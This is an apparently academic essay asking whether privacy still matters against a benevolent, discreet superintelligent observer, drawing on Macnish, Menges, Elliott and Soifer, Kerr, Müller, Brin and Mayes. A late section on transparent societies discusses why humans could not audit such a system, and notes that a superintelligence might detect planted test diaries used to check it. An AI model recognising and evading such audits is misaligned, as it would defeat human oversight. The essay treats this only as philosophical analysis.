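# Would Privacy Still Matter Against a Trustworthy, Benevolent Superintelligence?

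## What is being asked, and what the observer is assumed to be

Privacy concerns how much others know about a person, how closely they can watch that person, and who gets to decide. Most defences of privacy point to what other people might do. For example, an employer who learns of an illness may refuse a promotion, and a thief who learns a password may empty an account. A superintelligence is an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Suppose one could observe everyone, never misused what it learned, and wanted what is good for people by their own standards. The employer and the thief would learn nothing from it. Would anyone still have a reason to want privacy from the superintelligence?

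Some of the intuitions that bear on this hypothetical case are more than a century old. In their 1890 essay *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis argued that American common law already contained a right to privacy, and that newspapers and photography had made it urgent to recognize that right by name. They wrote that each person may ordinarily decide how far their thoughts, sentiments and emotions reach others. They gave a casual letter or a diary entry the same protection as the most valuable poem, in a passage quoted in the privacy entry of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

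### What privacy covers

Privacy has no single definition in ordinary speech, philosophy or law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry, which distinguishes informational from decisional privacy. Informational privacy concerns what others know about a person. Decisional privacy is the freedom to make certain decisions without interference, and the United States Supreme Court relied on it to protect contraception and, until 2022, abortion. The question about the superintelligence concerns informational privacy. Whether the system may override people's choices is a separate problem, because it could know everything about a woman without interfering in her choices, or take them away while knowing very little about her.

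Munch and Mainz (2023), in *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, conclude that a person can lose informational privacy either when someone forms a well-founded belief about their personal matters or when someone perceives those matters. They describe a drunk person who looks into a woman's safe with an X-ray device and sees a nude photograph of her. Knowing that drink can cause hallucinations, this person dismisses the sight and forms no belief about what she looks like. Munch and Mainz judge that she has still lost privacy. Their account can also apply to a superintelligence that perceives nothing in the human sense, because it would still form enormous numbers of well-founded beliefs.

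Other people have mostly had to learn a person's thoughts from what that person writes, says or does, which is one reason diaries come up so often in this literature. *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (Elliott and Soifer, 2022) discusses networks of devices built to anticipate people's behaviour and even their desires. A superintelligence might carry that kind of inference much further, to thoughts a person never expressed.

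### Access and control

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to lose privacy. On the access account, a person loses it only when someone actually obtains information about them or perceives them. On the control account, a person can lose it earlier, when they no longer control who can obtain the information.

Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, describes a case in which the control and access accounts of privacy lead to different conclusions. Someone leaves a diary on a café table and returns half an hour later to find it in front of a stranger. The stranger hands it back and explains that she kept it safe and never opened it. For thirty minutes the owner had no control over who might read the diary, so on the usual control account the owner lost some privacy. Macnish, who defends the access account, thinks the owner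 was frightened but lost no privacy, because nobody read the diary.

The café is an analogy for mass surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British signals intelligence agencies, NSA and GCHQ, had collected internet and phone data in bulk, most of which no analyst ever read. Critics called this a mass invasion of privacy, while the NSA's director said that the agency's programmes protected privacy. Macnish argues that the critics understood privacy as control over information, and the director understood it as a matter of whether anyone accesses that information. He still thinks that taking control of people's information can harm them, sometimes more gravely than reading it would.

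Some cases are awkward for the access account. Julie Inness, whom Macnish treats as the most thorough defender of the control account, pointed out that a woman who lets a trusted friend read a personal letter would hardly complain of having less privacy, since she has let the friend into her private life. Macnish replies that the woman does have less privacy, but has exchanged it for intimacy, which is worth more to her. Inness also imagined someone hiding under the bed from a peeping Tom, and thought it wrong to call this a mere threat to privacy. Macnish concedes that the man has intruded on a private space by looking into the bedroom, but denies that having to hide is a further loss of privacy.

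Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, tries to defend the control account by distinguishing two kinds of control. Leeway control is the ability to choose whether someone learns a thing. Source control requires only that, if the information reaches anyone, it does so because its owner was the right kind of source, for instance by letting it out voluntarily and with an understanding of what was at issue. To show the difference, he changes the café story. The stranger now intends to read the last entry before three o'clock, and she is too strong for the owner to stop her. At five to three the owner, worried about a failing memory, asks her to read that entry. The owner had no choice about whether she read it, but she read it because the owner asked. Menges argues that privacy consists in source control. On his view, the owner of the unopened diary loses no privacy,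 and neither does the owner of the letter shown to a friend, though he admits that his intuition about sharing with friends conflicts with Macnish's.

This disagreement matters less if a superintelligence reads a diary without asking, because access theorists and both kinds of control theorist will agree that the owner has lost privacy, and differ only about when and why. The disagreement remains important in two situations. A superintelligence might be able to read everything but refrain, like the stranger in the café. Or people might invite it to read, in which case Macnish would say they have less privacy than before and Menges would say they have just as much. But the invitation has to cause the reading. If the observer reads every page as it is written, without waiting for an invitation, even a person who welcomes its attention is not the source of what it knows.

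In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) distinguish having privacy from having a right to it. A woman who invites strangers to watch her at home has less privacy, but the strangers have not violated her right. They also define a demanding kind of control, "Republican Control", which a person has only if the other party lacks the ability to get access. A superintelligence that could observe everyone would deprive everyone of this control even before it observed anyone.

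### The observer and the diarist

There is little to discuss unless the observer understands what it takes in. Elliott and Soifer compare being watched by a neighbour's cat with being watched by the neighbour. The cat may make some people a little self-conscious, but it does not threaten privacy as the neighbour would, because it attaches no meaning to what it sees. In 2022 they concluded that data-gathering AI systems were more like the cat. That conclusion is hard to extend to a superintelligence, which by definition would be better than people at making sense of a text. Someone might still doubt that any machine grasps meaning in the relevant way. If none does, privacy in Elliott and Soifer's sense would not be at stake. The harder case, which this report considers, is an observer that understands a diary at least as well as a human reader does.

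Four further properties make it trustworthy. It is competent, meaning that it does not misread people and that no thief or government can extract its records. It is benevolent by people's own standards, so if a woman values solitude more than comfort, it counts solitude as part of her good and does not substitute its own theory of what is good for her. It is discreet and tells no one, including its makers, what it has learned. It is also stable, so its aims and discretion will be the same in fifty years, whoever comes to power in the meantime. AI researchers would call most of this alignment, meaning that the goals an AI system actually pursues match what people want from it. Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment in a superintelligence, but the thought experiment assumes it.

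Macnish attributes part of the ordinary fear of losing control over information to the incentives of whoever gains it. If the diary belongs to a celebrity and contains confessions of adultery, the stranger can choose to sell them, profiting while the celebrity is harmed. Under the assumptions made here, the observer has no such incentive and would not act on one if it did. It most resembles another of Macnish's café strangers, who reads the diary out of salacious interest, lies about it, hands it back and never uses what she read. Macnish counts this as a loss of privacy but not of security, and thinks it less harmful than a bluff in which the stranger demands money without having read anything.

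However, the assumptions describe only the observer, not what people believe about it. The bluff works because the victim thinks the stranger has read the diary. Similarly, people might fear a perfectly trustworthy observer because they do not know it is trustworthy, or feel at ease with an untrustworthy one.

A woman keeps a diary at home, in which she writes about her work, her marriage and a religious faith she is no longer sure of. One evening she drafts an angry letter to her sister about something that happened years ago. The next day she decides not to send it and puts it in a drawer. The superintelligence reads both the diary and the letter, and her sister never hears of the letter. The two differ slightly, because she wrote the letter for her sister before deciding not to send it, while she never meant the diary for any reader.

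The diarist may know that the observer reads what she writes, or it may read covertly. She can begin to write more carefully only if she knows or suspects that she is being read, so worries about how watching affects behaviour apply mainly when the observer is known. If watching is wrong in itself, it is wrong in both cases. Uncertainty is a separate concern. In a 1983 judgment on the census, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that people who cannot tell what others know about them may be much less free to make their own plans.

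She may have accepted the reading, or the observer may have imposed it. On the model of informed consent that Menges adapts, she accepts it only if she understands what is at issue, intends the information to flow, and is not coerced or manipulated, so a lack of protest is not enough. She therefore can't accept a wholly covert reading, although she could agree in advance to readings whose timing she will never learn. Her acceptance is also doubtful if she knows that refusing would make no difference.

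It also matters whether the observer can see only her behaviour, including what she writes, or her thoughts as well. If it sees only her behaviour, she can still keep a sentence private by not writing it down. An observer of her thoughts would know both the sentence and her reasons for leaving it out.

The observer may only know things, or it may also act on them. If it is covert and never acts, her life goes as it would have gone without it. If it acts, it might gather from the letter that the old quarrel still weighs on her and suggest a good week to ring her sister. She may welcome the suggestion, but it reveals what the observer knows. Acting can also make it harder for the observer to be discreet. If it prompts the sister to ring instead, the sister may well wonder why and guess something of what is in the drawer.

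### The misuse argument

Why should anyone want control over information about themselves? What Elliott and Soifer call the standard answer is that others might use the information to do harm, by denying a loan, say, or stealing an identity. They name this a security interest, and distinguish it from privacy per se, a person's interest in how others perceive them. If the standard answer were the whole answer, the following argument would go through:

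1. Privacy matters only because others may misuse what they learn about a person.
2. A trustworthy superintelligent observer never misuses what it learns.
3. Therefore privacy does not matter against such an observer.

Misuse here means any use that harms the person or works against their good as they see it. The word "only" in line 1 is essential, because without it privacy might also matter for a reason that the observer's good conduct doesn't remove. Line 3 applies only to this observer. The diarist's sister, employer and government are as capable of misuse as ever, so she keeps every ordinary reason for hiding the letter from them. People who argue for a transparent society, in which everyone can see everyone else, are defending a much broader claim than line 3.

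Most of the objections are to line 1. Defenders of dignity hold that watching a person can wrong them without harming them. Others think people need some freedom from observation for self-authorship, which is the forming of one's own character, opinions and relationships, including the choice of what to show to whom. The chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful and harmless acts because someone is or may be watching, can do harm without any misuse, as when a diarist censors her own diary. Those who object to domination, meaning subjection to another's unchecked power to interfere whether or not that power is ever used, also accept that the observer behaves perfectly but deny that this is enough.

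Line 2 can be doubted for different reasons. We might not be able to know that the observer has the properties it is supposed to have, or that it will keep them. And an observer that reads a diary against the diarist's wishes might not be serving her good by her own standards. Idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected longer and more clearly, bear directly on line 3. If such preferences settle what matters for the diarist, and she would still want the drawer shut after that reflection, then line 1 or line 2 must be false.

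## The argument that privacy only guards against misuse by other people

Suppose the diarist teaches at a church school. The headteacher finds her diary in the staffroom, reads it, and learns that she is no longer sure of her faith. He wants only believers on his staff, so he lets her contract lapse, and she loses her income. The harm took five steps: he had access to what she wrote, he formed a belief about her, he had a motive for using that belief against her, he acted on it, and the act did damage.

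Breaking this chain at any step would have helped her. A law against religious discrimination targets the act, and savings reduce the damage. Locks, passwords and the custom of not reading other people's diaries are all meant to limit access. It makes sense to put so much effort into access, the first step, because once the headteacher knows, she can't make him forget, she has little influence over what he wants, and she may never be able to prove why he let her contract lapse.

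A trustworthy superintelligent observer takes the first two steps more easily than any headteacher could, because it reads everything and its beliefs are accurate. Accuracy matters because even well-meaning people do harm by mistake. The headteacher might have done so if he had mistaken a passage she copied from a novel for her own opinion. But nothing in the diary gives the observer a reason to act against her, because it wants her life to go well by her own standards. It is also discreet, so it doesn't start new chains, as the headteacher could have done by telling the school's governors, who would each have had motives of their own.

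On this view, privacy is a crude substitute for certainty about other people's motives and discretion. People hide things because they cannot inspect or control the motives of whoever might find out. If they had that certainty about someone, they would have no reason to hide anything from that person.

Elliott and Soifer describe harm in much the same way. In one of their examples, a disgruntled customer learns someone's home address and goes there to attack them. Learning the address does no harm until the customer acts on it. Some people draw the same conclusion about government surveillance. Techdirt's *Chicago Law Professor Claims No Privacy In Your Emails* (2013), a hostile report, attributes to the law professor Eric Posner the view that people have no privacy to lose in their emails so long as nobody uses the content to detain or harass them. This view is much harder to defend for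 a government than for the superintelligent observer, because governments have officials with ambitions and grudges, and a later government may want the same emails for other purposes.

Decision theory offers a further reason to welcome such an observer. An agent that chooses well, and is free to ignore what it learns, cannot expect to do worse by learning more. Let *a* be the observer's action, *s* what it learns by reading, and *u* how well things turn out for the woman. Then

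E[ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *s*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*).

The left side is the expected result if the observer reads first and then picks the best action, and the right side is the expected result if it picks without reading. In the case of the unsent letter to her sister, suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the old quarrel still troubles her and that she has got over it. Suggesting that she ring her sister is worth 10 to her if the quarrel still troubles her and −6 if it does not, since it reopens something she had settled. Making the suggestion without reading the letter has an expected value of half of 10 minus half of 6, which is 2. If the observer reads the letter first and the letter shows which is true, it makes the suggestion only when that will help, and the expected value rises to half of 10, or 5.

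The inequality assumes that reading changes nothing except what the observer knows, so it may fail if the woman starts to write differently because she has a reader. It also counts only the results of what the observer does afterwards, and treats the reading itself as harmless. If having the letter read harms her by 4, whatever happens afterwards, the gain of 3 becomes a loss of 1. Anyone who defends the misuse argument has to explain why the reading itself should count as harmless.

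### The interest that misuse leaves out

Even if nothing bad follows from a person being read, a human reader would still form a view of her. That is enough to affect what Elliott and Soifer call privacy per se, as distinct from her interest in security. People's views of her depend on what they know or believe, so she has a reason to want some control over that knowledge, which lets her show different sides of herself to different people. To suggest how deep this interest is, Elliott and Soifer retell Rousseau's story, which they admit is poor history, about the first humans to live together. When these people danced, each immediately wanted the others to think them the best dancer, though none of them feared anything the others might do.

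Neither interest is just a part of the other, since each can be harmed without the other. An algorithm that refuses someone a loan without any human seeing their file harms their security interest, even though nobody thinks less of them. Elliott and Soifer take a similar example from Macnish, in which a robot gathers evidence that someone has broken the law and starts legal proceedings without any person forming a view of the offender. Conversely, a perfect voyeur, who watches but never does harm with what he sees, intrudes on privacy per se without harming the security interest.

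Elliott and Soifer also claim that people who say they are worried about privacy and AI are usually worried about security. They support this with examples and conceptual argument rather than a survey, but the claim is plausible, since someone who asks what a company does with her data generally wants to know how it could affect her. If Elliott and Soifer are right, a trustworthy observer would relieve most of the worries people now express about AI and privacy.

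This supports the misuse argument less than it may seem to. The argument's first line says that privacy matters *only* because others may misuse what they learn, and what people usually complain about cannot establish that. People complain about the most pressing danger. A man who thinks thieves have his bank details is unlikely to mention a subtler interest in how they perceive him.

A defender of the argument therefore has to show that privacy per se has no weight at all against this observer, not just that it has little. Elliott and Soifer accept that other interests can override privacy per se, and a society might reasonably decide that the benefits of a superintelligent observer were worth some loss of privacy. But privacy would still matter in that case, because people would be giving up something of value for something they valued more.

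One way to argue for zero weight is to explain privacy per se as an old fear for one's safety rather than a separate interest. Elliott and Soifer remark that judging whom to rely on in a crisis probably had great survival value for a species whose members defended one another. A defender of the misuse argument could use this against them by claiming that people care about others' opinions because a bad reputation has always meant losing help. That fear would have no purpose where no loss of help could follow.

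I do not think an interest's origin can settle its present value in this way. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it kept children alive, but hardly anyone concludes that this love would lose its point if children no longer needed protection.

The other way is to accept that privacy matters in itself among people, but to deny that a machine's perceptions count.

### Whether a machine's reading counts

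In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the NSA to listen in, without court orders, on communications to and from the United States and some within it. *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller 2009) collects several defences that appealed to the programme's use of computers. The former attorney general Edwin Meese said that it was not eavesdropping but "just surveillance". Charles Fried, solicitor general under Reagan, asked whether impersonal, computerized screening truly violated anyone's privacy.

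Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, defended this argument bluntly in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), writing that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Computers first searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. He reasoned that this invaded nobody's privacy because a computer is not sentient, and that it kept intelligence officers from seeing most private data. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) quoted the passage to attack it, but agreed that computers were not sentient and could not really do anything by themselves.

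The idea has some intuitive support. As Müller says, it would seem silly to worry about the phone company's computer, which processes everyone's call minutes and prints the bills. But Posner's comparison is too favorable to machines. He credits them with keeping human officers away from most private data, but officers could not have read it all anyway. Müller recalls that the East German secret police, who steamed letters open and paid people to read them, checked all the post arriving from the West but could not get through all the outgoing post. *Peeping HALs* (Calo 2010) recounts a warning from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who suggested in 1976 that a shortage of listeners might be the only reason many governments did so little surveillance. Weizenbaum foresaw machines that would discard the uninteresting phone calls and give agents transcripts of the rest. Three decades later,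 Posner described much the same procedure and counted it as a protection.

Posner's procedure still involved people. A critic in The New York Review of Books reported that Posner would let agents follow up every communication the computer treated as suspicious, and that he thought the harm to liberty would be minimal as long as people knew the computer was looking only for terrorists. That condition is about the purpose of the search, so it belongs with the misuse argument. His separate point about sentience fits a discreet superintelligence better than it fitted the NSA, because no agent would receive the results. If a machine's reading doesn't count, the superintelligence could read every diary in the world without reducing anyone's privacy.

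Sentience seems to be the wrong test, however. In *Nonstandard Observers and the Nature of Privacy*, Elliott and Soifer (2014) ask what makes observation by some non-human observers different from observation by ordinary people. Their example of a neighbour's cat counts against Posner's answer. The cat is surely sentient, since it sees and hears and probably has feelings about some of what it sees, yet it poses little threat to privacy. Sentience is therefore not enough to make an observer's watching matter.

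The cat attaches no meaning to what it sees. Meaning in Elliott and Soifer's sense includes something of the observer's own reaction. For example, the neighbour might think the diarist's letter is cruel or brave.

They apply the same test to stored data. If a system gathers information about a woman and nobody ever opens the file, nobody's opinion of her is based on it, so her privacy is at risk but not yet lost. To the objection that the system's own profile of her amounts to an opinion, they reply that the two are not very alike, since the system doesn't understand what it has recorded. They also point out that much of the information in AI systems is anonymous, and compare this to a woman who has to go out in public with only a small towel and wraps it round her head so that nobody can tell who she is. These points don't apply to a superintelligent observer that knows whose diary it is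 reading. If it also understands the diary, its profile of the diarist is an opinion of her, and a more detailed one than any neighbour could form.

#### Müller's dilemma

Müller argues, against those who defend computer screening, that data mining breaches people's privacy whether or not the machine understands their data. If the machine understands the data, it has breached their privacy, just as a human reader would. If it does not, a human being has to complete the analysis and breaches their privacy in doing so.

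He supports the second half with evidence about how well such searches work. A program that looks for something as rare as terrorism has to search broadly, and it flags many innocent people. In 2006 the *Washington Post* reported that an American terrorism list held 325,000 names. Officials answered that some people were listed under several names and that the true number of people was just over 200,000. Even experts who favoured data mining thought its results should not trigger law enforcement automatically, so a person had to review the cases.

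Müller tries to make his argument work even if the agency doing the searching is totally benevolent, because in practice people will not agree about an agency's motives, and a malicious agency will not admit to its own. He can assume benevolence because he treats privacy as a right that only the person's consent or a properly made law can set aside, not as one good to weigh against others. On this view, good intentions do not excuse a breach. But this will not persuade someone who accepts the misuse argument, because although Müller shows that a machine with understanding would breach the diarist's privacy, he does not try to explain what she would lose if no harm came of it.

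The dilemma also has a gap that did not matter when Müller wrote the paper in 2007. Programs then needed human help because they were bad at the job, but a superintelligence would not need it. Müller cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that no computer can understand anything just by being a computer. Someone who agrees with Searle could say that a superintelligence might sort the world's diaries flawlessly and answer any question about them without understanding a word, and without any person looking at a page. The second half of the dilemma would then be false. I think this is the best remaining version of Posner's position.

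#### Kerr's reply

In *Schrödinger's Robot*, Kerr (2019) argues that an observer can reduce someone's privacy without being sentient or thinking at a human level. Kerr names two other legal scholars, Bruce Boyden and Matthew Tokson, who share Posner's view that only human observers can reduce privacy, and thinks that most of the jurists and scholars who have considered the matter agree with them.

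Kerr begins with a definition from the philosopher David Matheson. A person has privacy about a fact in relation to another party if, and only if, that party does not know the fact. The philosopher Martijn Blaauw made this definition more flexible by arguing that privacy comes in degrees, and that the other party can reduce it without having full knowledge, for example by holding a true belief with some justification. Whether a machine can reduce someone's privacy therefore depends on whether it can have a justified belief about them. Kerr adopts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it.

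To illustrate this, Kerr imagines a pregnant woman called Kashmir. Someone who has never seen her notices an unusual combination of goods in her shopping cart, including skin lotion, mineral supplements and a blue rug, and correctly concludes that she is pregnant. The American retailer Target used an algorithm to make similar inferences and marketed to the women it identified. Kerr sees no reason why an algorithm's conclusion should not reduce Kashmir's privacy if a person's does.

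One objection is that reliability is too easy to achieve to be enough for knowledge. A thermometer reliably registers the temperature, but it doesn't know that the room is cold. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars concluded that a knower must also recognize that its own reports are reliable. This requirement rules out thermometers, but it may also rule out small children, who plainly know some things. Robert Brandom, who works in the same tradition, requires only that the knower grasp what would rationally support its claim, even if it can't state the reasons.

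Kerr thinks that some existing robots meet this weaker requirement. His main example is Xavier, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University that used uncertain sensor readings to keep revising its estimate of where it was. This seems generous, because a robot can work out its position in a corridor without having the concepts that fill a diary, such as marriage or lost faith. Kerr himself doubts that devices such as Amazon's Alexa form any beliefs, and says that they reduce privacy only when they pass information to something more sophisticated. The doubt about Xavier doesn't extend to a superintelligence, which could explain what a diary entry meant, what would count in favour of another reading, and how often its readings turned out to be right. It would meet Brandom's requirement and probably Sellars's too.

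#### Understanding without consciousness

A superintelligence might understand a diary without being conscious, so a reader may not have to be conscious. Understanding a diary means grasping what its sentences mean, what follows from them and what they reveal about the writer. Being conscious means having experiences, as a cat probably does without understanding diaries.

There is a case for requiring both. People feel embarrassed in front of somebody. If the observer has no experiences, arguably nobody thinks less of the woman for her letter, however well the system can describe what is wrong with it. Elliott and Soifer's phrase about the observer's own reaction could also mean a reaction the observer feels.

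A woman who hides a letter from her neighbour doesn't want him to judge that she was cruel to her sister, remember it, and expect cruelty from her in future. She isn't concerned about the sensations he would have as he read the letter. A system without consciousness could still judge, remember and expect, at least in the sense that matters for how it regards her. If a doctor proved that her neighbour had never been conscious, I doubt she would hand it to him, although intuitions about such a strange case are weak evidence.

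Her discomfort would not settle the question either, because people are uncomfortable even in front of machines that understand nothing. Calo describes how people respond to robots and programs with human features as though a person were there, even when the machine collects nothing. Weizenbaum wrote an early program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's answers into questions, or printing filler such as "I see" when it had no suitable response. He was so disturbed by how readily users treated it as a person that he wrote a book about what computers should never do. Calo worries that such machines will leave people with too little solitude. He may be right, but that is a different complaint from objecting that the machine knows something.

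Today's language models make the question less hypothetical than it was for Posner. They can summarize a diary, suggest what its author is ashamed of, and use someone's published writing to infer things she never meant to disclose. The programs that searched messages for phone numbers in 2005 could do none of this. Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities amount to understanding, and there is no accepted test for whether language models are conscious.

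The claim that machines do not count as observers was strongest when machines understood least, and it is weakest for a superintelligence. The only version that might still hold is that a machine must be conscious to count as an observer, but this is an odd basis for the misuse argument. If scientists discovered that the observer had been conscious all along, this view would imply that everyone had lost their privacy years earlier, even though the observer had treated them no differently from an unconscious one.

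None of this refutes the misuse argument. Kerr makes what he calls a modest claim, that machines can *reduce* privacy, and treats whether they wrong anyone by doing so as a separate question. He allows that a trustworthy AI might conceivably use people's information without violating their expectations of privacy. A defender of the misuse argument can therefore give up Posner's position, agree that the diarist loses privacy when the observer reads her diary, and still ask why she should mind.

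### A leak without misuse

In an online debate about privacy and blackmail, one participant granted that a world of angels would need less privacy, but doubted that getting rid of privacy would create one. That doubt doesn't apply to the misuse argument, which assumes that the superintelligence is an angel and leaves people as they are. But this raises another difficulty, because the superintelligence has to act among people who are not angels and who can see what it does.

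Suppose the woman has been drinking heavily and has decided to stop. She has told nobody but has written about it in her diary. She has asked the observer to suggest her route home each evening, and it usually sends her down Mill Street. Tonight a new bar there is giving away free wine, so the observer suggests the longer way through the park. Her neighbour, who is leaving at the same time, also asks for a route and gets Mill Street as usual. He knows that the street is clear and the only unusual thing about it is the bar. He wonders why the observer is keeping her away from it.

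Suppose there are 200 women about whom he knows as much as he knows about her, and 10 of them are trying to stop drinking. The observer sends 9 of those 10 through the park. It also sends 19 of the other 190 that way, for reasons unconnected with drink. So 28 women walk through the park, and 9 of them are trying to stop. Her detour tonight should therefore raise his estimate of the chance that she is trying to stop from 5% to about 32%. If the same thing happens next week near a different bar, and the two detours are otherwise independent, the figure rises to 81%.

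The observer has told him nothing and has done only what she would want by her own standards. Still, he now has a fairly well-founded belief about something she kept to herself, and we have not assumed that he is benevolent or discreet. He may mention it to the headteacher, so her security interest is at stake again, even though he never had access to the diary. Target's marketing has the same weakness, since anyone who sees an advertisement for baby clothes in the post can guess what the algorithm predicted.

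An action reveals nothing about a secret only if onlookers would expect it equally whether or not the secret were true. The observer could achieve this by sending women who have no difficulty with drink through the park just as often as those who do. But in the example that means sending 171 of the 190 instead of 19, so 152 more women would take the long way home for no benefit. The observer could invent a reason, such as roadworks, but that would be lying. It could also behave as if it had never read the diary, but then it would send the woman who wrote it past the free wine. Kerr mentions norms of tact that sometimes require people to ignore what they know in this way, and wonders whether such norms would work the same way for a machine.

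A superintelligence could at least predict what the neighbour would infer, estimate how much the woman would mind, and suggest the park only when the detour was worth the risk to her. It would be better to ask her beforehand how she wanted it to handle such cases. The second line of the misuse argument therefore has to define discretion as both telling no one and avoiding actions that reveal more about her than she would accept. This will sometimes make the superintelligence less helpful, and some risk will remain whenever she prefers the help.

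If the observer is discreet in this sense, the woman has no security reason to keep her diary from it. It will not harm her, and it will expose her to other people only as far as she is willing to risk for its help. She might still prefer that it not know about the drinking. The misuse argument gives her no reason to give up that preference, because it shows only that the preference cannot rest on a fear of harm.

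## Arguments for a transparent society, applied to a superintelligent observer

Even if the woman has a reason to hide her drinking from the observer, she might be better off in a world where nobody could hide much. Several writers have defended pervasive observation by watchers far less trustworthy than the one assumed here. Replacing those watchers with a benevolent superintelligence strengthens some of their arguments but undermines the most famous one.

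### Watching the watchers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin thought that cheap cameras and databases would soon record nearly everything about everyone, and that societies could decide only who got to look. If only governments and companies could look, they could mistreat everyone else in secret. Under what Brin calls reciprocal transparency, everyone could look, so an official's victims could expose him.

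Brin also expects transparency to protect privacy. *In Defense of a Transparent Society* compares two restaurants. In one, the tables are in the open, so other diners notice anyone who leans over to listen. In the other, paper screens surround the tables, and a snoop can press an ear to the paper unseen. Brin thinks people have more privacy in the open room. He also reports that after all 70 uniformed officers in Rialto, California, began wearing video cameras in 2012, complaints against them fell by 88% and their use of force by 60%. Those figures compare two years in one small force, so other changes may have contributed.

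The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that disclosure helps the stronger side more. A policeman can do much more with a driver's secrets than the driver can do with the policeman's. Boing Boing (2008) added that nobody can be sure the powerful are disclosing everything, citing a secret British tax-filing system for the very rich. The novelist and biologist Peter Watts compared looking back at the authorities to a staring contest with a 200-kilogram animal that treats eye contact as a threat. Brin agreed that this is dangerous for someone alone, but proposed dividing power so that courts, companies and campaign groups watch one another and ordinary people can side with whichever is useful.

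To check an official's abuse by watching back, a citizen has to see what the official does, recognize the abuse, and be able to get it stopped. Someone who films an official beating a person can do all three, because anyone can recognize a beating and a judge can punish it. A diarist can't do the same to a superintelligence that reads her diary. She can't see it reading, and if it published a complete record of its reasoning, she couldn't finish the record or understand much of it.

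Other people could inspect the record on her behalf, but there would be too few of them. Suppose the observer draws a thousand conclusions a day about each of 8 billion people, and one person in a thousand works as an inspector, checking a hundred conclusions a day. The inspectors would check 800 million conclusions out of 8 trillion, or one in 10,000. They would probably find a common fault if they could recognize it, but they would almost certainly miss a single betrayal of one diarist. They would also have to read about her marriage and her faith to judge whether the observer had understood them, so she would lose some of the privacy from other people that the observer's discretion protects. If they did find a fault, it is unclear how they could correct a system much better at planning than they were.

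Brin accepts that people won't be able to keep track of such minds. In his essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes that AI systems catch one another cheating, and that each have a separate identity so that others can hold it to account. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* (2023), he suggests rewarding them with memory or processing space for exposing a rival's faults, and warns that this rivalry cannot exist if one company or government controls them all. Brin (2026) suggests that a powerful AI might choose reciprocal accountability for itself, because open competition produces more wealth and progress than any other system.

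Having rival superintelligences audit the observer could work only if there were several of roughly equal ability. Even then, people would have to trust the auditors instead of the observer, and an auditor checking how the observer had read a diary might have to read the diary too. Audits could still provide some evidence. An auditor might plant a fake diary containing a secret and see whether the secret got out, although a superintelligence might recognize the fake.

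Published rules are another possible substitute. The philosopher G. Randolph Mayes, in *Privacy in a Transparent Society*, suggests giving governments freer access to personal information in exchange for tighter limits on its use. He builds on Daniel Weitzner's view that governments should be open about how they draw inferences when they gather evidence. A government that interfered in someone's life would have to explain the inferences that led it to do so. It might, for example, use private emails to investigate terrorism but not to investigate a cocaine habit described in them. Helen Nissenbaum, in a lecture described in Schneier's *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, argues against regulating only use, because collection already gives the collector power over people. With published rules, the diarist would at least know what the observer had promised, but she could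 detect a breach only if it had effects she could see.

Brin's argument gives very little support to the view that privacy matters *only* because of misuse. He wants everyone to be able to look because he thinks no watcher is good enough to go unwatched, and he calls one-way surveillance from above intolerable. Assuming the observer is trustworthy removes that worry, but it also removes his reason for favouring transparency. Brin also calls privacy an inherent human need, and says that diners regard snooping as worse than anything the snoop might overhear. Neither remark fits well with the misuse view.

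### A watcher that cannot do harm

Mayes comes much closer to that claim. He asks readers to imagine a "benign voyeur" that can learn everything about a person but cannot harm them or tell anyone who might. He thinks no rational person who understood what it was could be disturbed by it for long.

Mayes reasons that the right to privacy protects people's fundamental right to the mental space they need to deliberate and make decisions. In his view, learning a fact about a woman interferes with her deliberation only if she finds out that someone has learned it or if someone uses it to affect what she does. Otherwise, he says, learning it against her will no more violates her autonomy than baking brownies against her will.

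The comparison with brownies is circular. A woman usually has no stake in a stranger's baking, but she does have a stake in who reads her diary if, as Elliott and Soifer maintain, she has an interest in how others perceive her. Mayes accepts that people care how they appear to others, and not just because they fear what those others will do next. But he thinks this matters to their rights only when knowing they are being observed disturbs them.

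His conclusion is also narrower than the misuse argument's. He denies that the voyeur violates a fundamental right, but allows that privacy in other senses may be a good worth striving for and perhaps protecting by law. So the diarist could agree with him and still be sorry that something had read her diary.

The superintelligence also differs from Mayes's voyeur in that it could do a great deal of harm and chooses not to, whereas the voyeur cannot do any. Mayes thinks it reasonable to be disturbed by a well-meaning detective or social scientist, because they may be unable to prevent harmful consequences. The superintelligence is assumed to be able to prevent them, so that reason doesn't apply to it. People who object to domination dispute whether being safe from harm is enough when the watcher could still inflict it.

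### Solving crimes

James Stacey Taylor's *In Praise of Big Brother* (2005) and Stuart Armstrong's *Life in the fishbowl* (2013) appeal to what surveillance could achieve if abuse were contained. Neither argument requires the public to be able to watch the watchers. Taylor's case rests on benefits such as solved crimes and fewer wrongful convictions.

Armstrong gives a longer list of benefits in an excerpt that Gizmodo published. He predicts that few people would commit assault or burglary if they expected to be arrested within minutes. A child too frightened to report abuse could use the recordings years later. Recordings would usually settle who was guilty, so the police would need less power to search and question people on suspicion. Health services could catch epidemics early and quarantine very small areas, and rescuers would know where everyone had been when an earthquake struck. Armstrong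 says he would never argue that these benefits outweigh the downsides. His *Surrendering to big brother might be the least bad option* compares surveillance with other ways of eradicating crime, including drug treatments and targeted lobotomies.

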